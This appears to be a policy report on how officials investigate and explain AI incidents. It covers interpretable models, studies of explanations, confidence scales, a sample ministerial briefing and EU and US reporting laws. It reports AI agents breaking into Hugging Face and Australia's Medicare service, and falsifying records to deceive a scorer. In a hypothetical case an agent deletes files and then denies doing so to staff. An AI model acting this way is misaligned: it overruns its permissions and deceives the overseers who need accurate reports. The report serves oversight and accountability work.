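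A test on invented recipients cannot show whether the higher scores were accurate or how many real recipients the model affected. To judge accuracy, an investigator needs the results of fraud checks, preferably on people chosen at random, because a city that mostly checks people it already suspects will find most of its fraud among them.

New York's regulator could therefore say how a bank had treated hundreds of thousands of people, but it relied largely on the bank for the reasons behind any one decision. The journalists could test the reasons behind a score without relying on the city's explanation. The housing agency's staff have both the model and the past claims, so they can rerun the claimant's case without her change of address, then count how many other people lost their rent because they had moved.

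### Should high-stakes models be simple enough to read?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use models that people can interpret directly. Slack and colleagues summarise her case as being that explanations added afterwards may not be faithful to the model, and that they present correlations instead of the original computation.

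The agency could replace its model with a rule that starts at 20, adds 10 for a recent move, 30 for a gap in income, and another 20 if both apply. This rule gives the same four scores as the table. The claimant's lawyer can check her 80 points by hand and see that the two facts together raised her score by more than either would have alone.

The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, similarly advises organisations that process social or demographic data to prioritise interpretable models, such as regressions and decision trees, and to avoid black-box models. It accepts that black-box models may be the most effective for tasks like recognising speech or images.

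Simple models can be as accurate as complex ones, although the usual objection is that they are not. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues worry that banning complex models would keep banks from managing risk well, but they also cite a Canadian report that complex models do not always predict better. In tests by Krishna and colleagues, a simple regression and a neural network were each right 84 per cent of the time on the COMPAS data. On the German Credit data, the regression was right 74 per cent of the time and the network 70 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance with 200 test cases. Both datasets are small, and the COMPAS models were predicting the program's own risk category, not whether anyone reoffended. Still, nobody should assume that a complex model is better without measuring it. The agency can run both kinds on past claims and require anyone who wants the complex one to show what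 the agency would gain from it.

Another objection is that "interpretable" models can be hard to interpret. A decision tree with hundreds of branches is no easier to follow than many black boxes. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a suggestion that people can grasp only about seven rules at once, and Krishna and colleagues mention an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at catching mistakes.

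A readable model can also be unfair. The agency's rule shows that claimants lose 10 points for moving house, but not that many of those who move may be fleeing a violent partner. Staff would have to look at who the claimants are to learn that. Bordt and colleagues expect simple models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this where the supplier and the examiner have opposing interests.

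Rudin's argument is the stronger one for welfare fraud. The data fit in a table, a wrong score can leave a family unable to pay its rent, and the agency can measure how much accuracy it would lose by using a simple rule. If the complex model finds substantially more fraud at the same number of wrongful investigations, the minister has to choose between finding more fraud and using a rule that claimants can check. Until somebody has shown that it does, the agency should use the simple rule.

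## What makes an explanation usable by someone who is not a developer?

A claimant's lawyer can check a simple scoring rule by hand, but an official who sees the rule may still not notice when it gives a bad score. In tests on thousands of people, explanations often made people trust a system more without helping them tell when it was wrong.

### Do people notice errors when they can see how a model works?

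*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula, which in the New York version added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who saw a formula with two inputs were best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used a model with eight inputs and didn't see its formula. Both groups' estimates would have been more accurate, on average, if they had followed the model.

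The researchers also invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and in the fourth when a notice pointed out the odd mix of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula overloaded people with detail, so they overlooked how strange the flat was.

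The housing agency can copy both remedies. Technicians can write down their own theory before they read the developer's. If the agent normally deletes a few dozen files a night, the briefing should include that number next to the figure of 31,000.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied people who worked with an AI system about as accurate as themselves. They recruited 1,626 online workers to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence were right 89 per cent of the time. Highlighting the words behind the answer did not raise accuracy further.

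The explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, this helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes. Also showing people the case for the second most likely answer made them warier of uncertain advice but did not significantly improve their final decisions. A minister who reads the best rival explanation may likewise become more cautious without knowing which explanation is right, so she also needs to know what evidence would decide between them.

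More recent experiments used explanations in ordinary sentences. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on its predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and less predictable, which matters when an official has to decide by a deadline.

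*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers caution that these results do not show that people had learned to tell good advice from bad. If advice is usually right, accepting more of it improves the overall result even if people are no better at spotting errors.

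Some explanations may help with the narrower aim of making decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 online participants made parole decisions alone, with an AI's recommendation, and with a recommendation plus information about its fairness. The paper reports that decisions were fairer with the added information. The study is small, and a decision can be fairer without being more accurate.

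### From crowd workers to officials

Most of these participants had little at stake and no professional knowledge of the task. *Experimental investigations of judicial decision making* (2025), a review, found that in most experiments lay people behave very differently from judges on specifically legal tasks. It argues that only realistic experiments with real judges are likely to predict what judges do in court. *Man and machine* (2026) adds that laboratory studies give participants consistent, relevant information in every case, whereas the information a minister has during an incident is often neither consistent nor relevant.

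Studies of professionals suggest that experience changes the problem but doesn't remove it. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed recommendations that matched their own judgement, and explanations had no detectable effect on their trust. The experiment had four groups of about 31 officers each, so it could have missed a modest effect.

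Counsellors at a public employment service used a model that predicted long-term unemployment, and some also saw SHAP attributions. Those who saw them made worse decisions when the explanation included an input that contradicted what they already believed. The researchers attribute this to the conflict drawing attention away from other relevant inputs. Compared with a crowd worker, an experienced official may therefore be less likely to accept an explanation just because it is plausible, but more likely to accept one that matches what she already believes.

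Professional oversight can also fail when no explanation is involved. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 staff in banking and human resources were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI's advice as a fair one's.

People may also avoid explanations that would make a decision uncomfortable. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that could reveal that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. A minister who wants Friday's payments to go out might prefer not to ask who gave the agent an administrator's password, so staff should include that information in the briefing without being asked.

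Readers' approval is a poor test of an explanation. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2024) found that explanations in any form raised citizens' trust, possibly because people saw the authorities making an effort. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users welcomed explanations but did not accept more of the AI's advice or feel more confident in their decisions. Eye tracking showed that the explanations drew their attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge.

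One remedy is to make the evidence as easy to reach as the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes two main ways to stop people relying too much on AI. One encourages them to consider the evidence for themselves, and the other helps them understand the system through explanations or statements of how certain its outputs are. Explanations often fail to help people spot errors, so a briefing should not depend on them alone. It can also show the relevant line of the database log beside each claim, which takes little effort.

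None of these studies tested officials reading an incident briefing against a deadline, and most concerned advice from a model, whereas a minister must decide what to do about a model. The percentages should therefore not be applied to her. The general danger probably does apply, because a developer who says that an agent is safe to restart, and gives a convincing reason, is also offering advice with an explanation, and a deadline leaves her less time to check it.

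### Which explanation does each reader need?

In May 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, published guidance on explaining AI decisions to the people affected. The ICO's *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’* calls it a best practice document. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* lists six types of explanation, which the table adapts to the agency's incident.

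| Type | Question at the agency | Who needs it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Impact | Who will miss a payment, and what happens to them? | Minister by noon; households by Friday |
| Safety and performance | Is the agent still deleting files, and do the controls work? | Minister by noon |
| Responsibility | Who can stop the agent, who gave it its permissions, and whom can a household call? | Minister by noon; households by Friday |
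| Data | Which files, instructions and documents did the agent use? | Investigators, within days |
| Rationale | Why did it delete the files? | Investigators; minister before a restart |
| Fairness | Did the deletions hit some groups harder? | Minister and equality regulator, within weeks |

Each type of explanation can cover the outcome, meaning what happened in one case, or the process, meaning how the organisation built and governed the system. On Wednesday the minister mostly needs to know what happened. Process questions, such as whether the agency's rules required a clerk to approve mass deletions, matter more when she decides whether to let the agent resume.

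For urgent decisions, the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* recommends prioritising explanations of impact and of safety and performance. This suits the minister, but she also needs to know who can carry out her orders. The guidance presents these explanations as a way to reassure people, but hers must include any evidence that the agent is still dangerous.

A household needs much less information. A letter could tell a family that the agency lost their file, whether the money will arrive on Friday, and which number to call if it does not. The letter could leave out the wording of the agent's instructions, since that would not help the family pay the rent.

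### How sure are the investigators?

McDermid and colleagues warn that people will place unjustified trust in explanations presented as more rigorous or complete than they are. Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have long had to tell politicians how far to trust a conclusion.

In 1951, American analysts reported a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped write the report, asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. US intelligence rules now give each likelihood term a probability range, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely". Analysts state separately whether their confidence in a judgement is low, moderate or high, based on the quality of their information and reasoning. They may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

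The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also separates confidence from likelihood. It rates confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on how strong the evidence is and how well different lines of evidence agree. It adds a likelihood only when it can put a probability on a finding. In its reports, "likely" means 66 to 100 per cent, so an official who reads both kinds of report needs the number as well as the word.

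Early in an AI incident, a confidence scale is more useful than a probability scale because staff seldom have enough data to calculate the probability of a cause. The version below uses the three American confidence levels and ties each one to evidence, as the IPCC does. It has separate columns for events and causes because staff can confirm an event, such as missing files, without a replay.

| Confidence | A claim about what happened | A claim about why it happened |
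|---|---|---|
| Low | Only the agent's own account, or a log it could have edited | It fits the records, but so does at least one rival explanation |
| Moderate | One record that the agent could not edit | Records count against the main rivals, but nobody has tested the cause |
| High | Two independent records that agree, at least one beyond the agent's reach | Replays of the same version, in which changing only the suspected cause changed the behaviour |

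A line in the chain of thought, or an active feature inside the model, can help raise confidence in a suspected cause from low to moderate. Neither can raise it to high, because neither shows that the agent would have acted differently without that cause. Confidence in a developer's statement about its own training should stay low until someone outside the company has seen the records behind it.

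A confidence level applies to one specific claim. For example, the agency's replays with clearer wording would justify high confidence that the old wording contributed, but not that it was the only cause.

An estimate of likelihood is useful when the minister asks whether the deletion will happen again. If the agent deletes the files in 12 of 50 replays, the risk on a similar night is 24 per cent, which counts as "unlikely" under both the American rules and the IPCC's scale. Few people would describe that risk of losing 31,000 households' files as unlikely, so the briefing should say "about one in four".

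Nobody has tried this scale on real incidents, and two investigators might grade the same evidence differently. Printing the evidence next to the level lets the reader see why their grades differ.

### Did the agent "want" or "hide" anything?

Staff will be tempted to write that the agent "wanted" to clear the list or "hid" the deletion. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended such language when it helps people predict what a system will do. He called treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals the "intentional stance". For example, a chess player facing a computer does better to assume that it wants to win than to think about its circuits.

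Describing what an AI system was trying to do can also be useful after an incident. One account of the Hugging Face intrusion is that "the agents wanted to find out how the scorer worked". From that sentence, an official can predict that moving the benchmark's solutions would not have stopped them. Somebody would have to interpret a log of 17,000 actions before an official could make the same prediction from it.

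But the same language can mislead people about responsibility. "The agent decided to delete 31,000 files" leaves out whoever gave it an administrator's password, which may suit both the agency and the developer. McDermid and colleagues stress that people must answer for the decisions they make while developing a system.

Words such as "believed" and "hid" can turn a guess about the cause of an AI system's behaviour into an apparent finding. Anthropic, for example, later said that its first claims about what its attacking models believed had been too strong. "Hid" assumes even more, because it implies that the agent had the truth available and acted to keep it from someone. An agent's morning report may leave out a deletion only because the report form has no field for deletions.

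Words like "wanted" can be useful in an explanation, because an agent that keeps working around its controls needs stricter containment than one that makes a single mistake. Investigators can use "wanted" as a hypothesis if they also write down what it predicts. For example, if the agent wanted to clear the list, it should look for another way to do so when staff replay the incident with the delete command blocked, perhaps by emptying the files. If it stops and reports an error instead, "wanted" doesn't help explain its behaviour.

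A minister's briefing should describe what the agent did. "The agent deleted the files and then told staff that it had not" is almost as short as "the agent hid the deletion", and it will still be true if the explanation for the agent's behaviour changes.

### A briefing for the minister

This briefing for Wednesday morning is under 200 words long.

> As of 11:00 on Wednesday, the minister has until noon to decide whether to cancel the AI agent's power to delete files. Staff recommend doing so now. They can restore it later, and the agent can still prepare Friday's payments while staff check them. At 02:14 the agent deleted the files of 31,000 eligible households. Staff have high confidence in this because the database log, which the agent cannot edit, matches its transcript. The agent has deleted nothing since but is still running. The leading explanation is that it applied its instruction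 to delete duplicates too broadly. Staff have low confidence in this inference because the wording fits, but so do other explanations. They do not know whether somebody planted a command in a document the agent read, whether a supplier changed the software overnight, or whether the backup is complete. Signs of a planted command, or any further deletion, would change this assessment, and staff would then switch the agent off and prepare payments by hand. If the backup is incomplete, some households may miss Friday's payment whatever the minister decides. The head of operations, who approved the agent's permissions, can carry out the decision. The developer has not answered. The next report is due at 17:00.

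The decision comes first because the minister has an hour. The recommendation doesn't depend on the leading explanation, so she can accept it even if she doubts that explanation.

A bad briefing on the same incident might read like this.

> Overnight our AI assistant got confused and decided to purge 31,000 households that it believed were duplicates. It knew they were genuine but hid this from staff. A probe of its activations scored 0.93 for bulk deletion, and experts are 95 per cent confident that they have found the cause. The agent has apologised and promised not to do it again.

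This version leaves out what the minister has to decide, whether the agent is still running and what will happen on Friday. Its claims that the agent believed the files were duplicates and that it knew they were genuine contradict each other, and nobody has tested either. The probe's score sounds scientific, but it shows at most that the model represented a bulk deletion, which everyone already knew had happened. The 95 per cent figure has no stated basis, and a reader could take it for the chance that the agent is now safe. The apology is just text the model generated, and it draws attention away from the person who approved the permissions.

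Staff can check a draft by giving it to a colleague who took no part in the investigation. They should ask her what the minister has to decide and what is still unknown. Asking whether she found the draft clear would tell them much less, because people often like explanations that don't improve their decisions.

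## What can officials demand, from whom, and how quickly?

By Wednesday afternoon the developer of the housing agency's agent has still not answered, so staff have to look for evidence elsewhere. Several other organisations hold part of it. Some will hand it over when asked, but others will want a court order first.

### Who else holds evidence?

| Holder | What it usually has | What it usually lacks |
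|---|---|---|
| Deployer (the agency) | The agent's instructions, permissions and transcript, and the database log | Weights, training data, sometimes the raw chain of thought |
| Maker of the harness | Tool calls, the full text sent to the model, dates of updates | Anything from inside the model |
| Cloud host | Logins, network traffic, copies of disks | The reason for any of the activity |
| Tool provider, such as a database company | The commands it received, the key that authorised them, backups | What led the agent to send them |
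| Victim | Traces of what the agent did on its systems | The name of the model, and what the agent did elsewhere |
| A user's own computer | Saved conversations, command history, stored keys | Whatever ran only on a server |

The most useful evidence is sometimes held by an unexpected party. When an agent deleted PocketOS's data, the company that stored the data could recover it, but the model's developer could not. Hugging Face got much of its later timeline from a hijacked machine that belonged to another company's cloud customer. Some coding agents save their transcripts on the programmer's laptop, where a routine clean-up can delete them.

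The agency can ask its own suppliers for records under its contracts. A minister usually can't give orders to a cloud company, but police and prosecutors often can. Under the EU's rules on electronic evidence, they can order a provider in another member state to deliver data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. These orders are only for criminal cases, and on Wednesday nobody knows whether there has been a crime.

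Staff should ask every holder to preserve its records before arguing about who may see them. In the United States, officials can require many online service providers to keep existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its documents after the attack on Hugging Face, and Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena some weeks later.

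### What the EU's AI Act requires a provider to report

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that decide who gets public benefits. If one of these causes a serious incident, its provider must report it to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

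The European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider up to 15 days to report an incident after either the provider or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

A provider has to report as soon as it finds a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, even if it does not know why the system acted as it did. After reporting, it must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. Once it has told them, this restriction no longer applies, so an authority that receives such a notice should immediately ask for a copy of the unaltered version.

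These duties are much weaker for now because the rules they depend on are not all in force. Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, as Pustozerova and colleagues note. But Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027 for most uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery and lifts. It is hard to see how a regulator could enforce the reporting duty before then. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market by those dates only if their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

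The housing agency's agent might be exempt from the rules altogether. The Act's preamble lists detecting duplicates among many applications as an example of a narrow procedural task, which can be exempt. The agency could argue that its agent did only this, but a regulator could answer that an agent with the power to delete eligible households' files does much more than detect duplicates. The agency's fraud model, which can stop a person's rent, is much more likely to count as high-risk.

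Deployers of high-risk systems will have to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that this may be too short for an attack prepared gradually, and that the Act doesn't specify which details of an agent's actions the logs must include.

### What European regulators can inspect

The European Commission's *Article 74* entitles a national authority to a high-risk system's documentation and to the data used to train and test it. The authority can get the source code only if it needs it to judge whether the system complies with the AI Act, and only after other checks have failed or proved insufficient. The article does not mention model weights. Authorities can also use their ordinary product-safety powers, including unannounced inspections and reverse engineering, on deployers as well as providers.

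If the agency's system runs on another company's model, the system's maker may not have the information the authority needs. The authority can then ask the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. If one company made both the model and the system, the AI Office usually supervises that company directly. A national authority that suspects such a company of breaking the law may wait up to four months to hear whether the AI Office will act.

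Some officials may not know whom to call. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, updated after the July 2026 amendments, reports that only a limited number of member states had named their contact points. The Commission also had not published its final guidance on Article 73.

The AI Office has stronger powers over the developers of general-purpose models. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the Commission can demand any information it needs to judge whether a developer complies. The Commission sets a deadline in each request, and the developer risks a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer. *Article 92* also lets the AI Office test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, either to check compliance when it lacks enough information or to investigate a Europe-wide risk.

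Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access for these tests can include the model's weights, the servers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. Access can be as extensive as that of the developer's own employees. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the examiners did.

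With that access, investigators could restart a model in the middle of an incident, or steer its activations and compare the results. METR and Redwood Research could not even query the main model in the Hugging Face attack. The regulation does not mention transcripts of past runs, so the Commission would probably have to request them separately under Article 91.

The Commission must also consider whether its experts are independent, which includes looking at any contract they had with the developer or another provider in the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. If it did, the Commission might have few experts to choose from, because the people who understand these models best often work with the companies that make them.

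The AI Office can't evaluate a model in time for a decision due within hours, because it must first consult representatives of the member states and then write a request that gives its legal basis and reasons. In an urgent case, the Commission can instead order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before anyone has explained the model's behaviour. The evidence must suggest at first sight that the developer has broken the AI Act.

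artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives the starting date of these enforcement powers as 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack.

### Where the law asks for a cause

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains many of the details. It is voluntary, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply.

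Reports under the code are expected to contain much more explanation than those under Article 73. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a report includes the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Updates follow every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution, so officials may wait 14 months for the final analysis if an incident takes a year to resolve.

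According to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says this principle may not hold in practice. If it doesn't, a developer's lawyers will have good reason to keep the report's root cause section short.

People affected by a decision also have a right to an explanation, but it covers different information and would not provide the minister with new evidence. Suppose the agency's fraud model led staff to withhold a claimant's rent. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, she could ask the agency what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The agency, not the developer, would owe her that explanation, and it could probably answer without studying the model's activations.

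An article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right may add little in practice to the one in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The GDPR already lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision, and an organisation normally has one month to reply.

### Reporting in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of very large models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and generally allows 72 hours for reporting.

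| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Content | Explanation of the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | No list in the article | Only a likely link at first; an investigation must follow |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident with one of the most advanced models | 2 to 15 days, then updates | Timeline, harm, chain of events, response | Yes, a root cause analysis |
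| AI Act, Article 91 | Request from the Commission | Set in the request | Whatever it needs to judge compliance | If the request asks for one |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Request from a person harmed by a decision | None in the article | The system's role, main elements of the decision | Of the decision, not of the model's workings |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Date, why it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | No |
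| New York, RAISE Act | Similar, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Date, why it qualifies, short description | No |

A California official who receives such a report will know roughly what happened. To learn why, she has to ask again, and SB 53 does not give her office a power like the AI Office's to test the model.

SB 53 also has a high threshold. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or the start of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The deletion at the housing agency would almost certainly not count, even if 31,000 households missed a payment.

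### Do the rules cover models that nobody has released?

Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model. The Next Web points out that the AI Act's duties for advanced models may not cover it, because they begin when a developer puts a model on the market. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

OpenAI might still have had to report the remaining agents' part in the attack, because they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. The Act's preamble exempts a company's own model from the duties when the company uses it for purely internal processes, but only if these are not essential to its products and do not affect people's rights. A regulator could argue that an attack on another company's servers affects people's rights.

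The European rules probably don't cover most of what happened. The Act's exclusion for research does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach the real internet. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape badly.

California's law deals with internal use more directly. Incident reports must state whether internal use was involved, and the largest developers must regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models. It is less clear whether the Hugging Face incident meets the threshold for reporting, because nobody was injured. An incident without injuries can still qualify if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, provided that this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed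 to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified records to deceive an automated scorer during a test of hacking, not of deception. Whether that qualifies is debatable, and the developer makes the first judgement.

An official can't rely on these laws to learn about such incidents. She can ask developers directly whether unreleased models have acted outside their limits, and record any refusal to answer.

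### A late report: the Medicare portal

OpenAI apparently learned only in August that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare statistics service on 18 June 2026, and it told the government in September.

Most reporting deadlines start when the company becomes aware of an incident, so more than six weeks would have passed before they started. If OpenAI found out on 31 August, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 3 September and a 15-day limit on 15 September. A shorter deadline would have saved some time but could not have produced a warning in June, which would have required OpenAI to monitor its agents while they were working.

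Reports required in Europe and California go to the authorities there, so an Australian ministry would see them only if someone passed them on. The service's logs may have contained traces of the break-in, but nobody had told the Australians to look. A law could shorten that delay by requiring developers to notify the victim as well as the regulator. Governments can already ask large developers for a named contact and a promise to warn them directly.

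### An incomplete report: the Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day and played them a video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it saw only the part up to the first stop, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that staff had meant to show the video without explaining it, and that nobody from Cruise had mentioned the dragging aloud. It also found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly.

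The department learned about the dragging from another government agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety regulator, which were compulsory, had also left out the dragging. Cruise later paid $1.5 million to settle with that regulator and $500,000 in a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report.

So a legal duty to report quickly did not produce a full account, and two agencies exposed the gap by comparing notes. They could have found the missing fact by watching the last part of a video, without examining the taxi's software. The department would have done better to obtain the file on the first day than to watch it over a video call. With AI agents, officials can likewise ask for the original transcript, including everything after the point at which the developer considers the incident over.

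Engineers later found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so the taxi pulled over when it should have stayed where it was. The department had suspended the permits without that explanation, but the explanation mattered for the next decision, about what Cruise had to repair.

### Should developers set the terms of an investigation?

People disputed whether METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack was independent, because OpenAI had agreed the questions, supplied the transcripts and kept a right to remove non-public information.

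The Indian Express collected several of the objections. Buck Shlegeris is the chief executive of Redwood, whose chief scientist took part in the investigation. He said the investigation covered only a small part of the incident and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thinks it matters more that the agents broke deep into OpenAI's own systems, which was outside the agreed scope. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, argued that nuclear power and aviation companies also have trade secrets to protect, yet outsiders get access to their systems.

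Critics often have air-crash investigation in mind as the model. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to produce evidence and witnesses. The aircraft's manufacturer usually takes part, since it knows the machine best, but the board decides what to investigate and what to publish. Courts may not use the board's report in a lawsuit for damages, so a company risks less by answering frankly.

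Defenders of voluntary access can point to its speed. OpenAI staff connected their agents to Hugging Face on 20 July, outside researchers were on site on 29 July, and their report came out on 26 August. Under the AI Act, a national regulator that asks the AI Office for information about a model may wait up to 30 days just to receive it. OpenAI told The Indian Express that it had invited the researchers, had supported publication and considered the arrangement an important precedent. If critics punish the first company to give outsiders access, the next one may refuse.

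This is a serious argument, but the Hugging Face case is weak evidence for it. OpenAI let investigators in after the victim had already published an account of the attack, so the case shows little about what a developer does when nobody outside knows. In the Medicare case, the victim apparently knew nothing and did not hear until September. Moving quickly also risked wrong conclusions. OpenAI first offered only two days, and Ajeya Cotra of METR said that the team's view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six it eventually had. An official who acted on the findings from the first visit would have relied on a view that the investigators later abandoned.

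Compulsory access can also be quick. Air-crash investigators can leave for the site within hours because the law established their right of access long before the crash. European officials now have some access rights set out in advance, at least for models on the market. They would still need people who can read a thousand transcripts, and those people mostly work for the AI companies or a few small nonprofits.

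The fear that strict rules discourage disclosure is more convincing when companies are penalised for the incident itself. Cruise, however, paid its federal penalties for leaving information out of its reports. A law that protects prompt, complete reports from use in lawsuits and heavily penalises concealment would give companies a reason to report candidly, though some may still hide information in the hope that nobody finds out.

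Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic US congressman, told The Indian Express that he believed the attack was unprecedented but couldn't be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Reporting is voluntary under federal law, but not under California's. Subramanyam is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act and has asked to co-sponsor the AI Kill Switch Act. The two bipartisan bills would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.

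Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish their agents' traces, including what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publishing traces would let anyone check the developer's account of an incident, but it would also reveal attack methods and perhaps stolen passwords and personal data. For most incidents, it seems better to require companies to give the traces confidentially to a public investigator.

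The strongest case is for a law that gives officials compulsory access in serious incidents, with voluntary access as a faster first step. Until such a law exists, an official who needs a developer's cooperation can negotiate the terms. She should ask for copies of the records to study outside the company's offices, and for permission to pursue evidence beyond the agreed dates. If she is refused either, her report should state what the developer refused.

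## How can a system be made explainable before an incident?

Officials can't obtain a record that nobody made, however strong their legal powers. A US inquiry into a fatal crash in 2018 explained in detail what a machine did in the final seconds before the crash because the machine had recorded them.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed.

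| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still after each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
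| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer round her; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert to the operator; plan to slow down gradually |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the type changed. Each time it reclassified a woman walking steadily across the road, it therefore treated her as a new object with no past movement. The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

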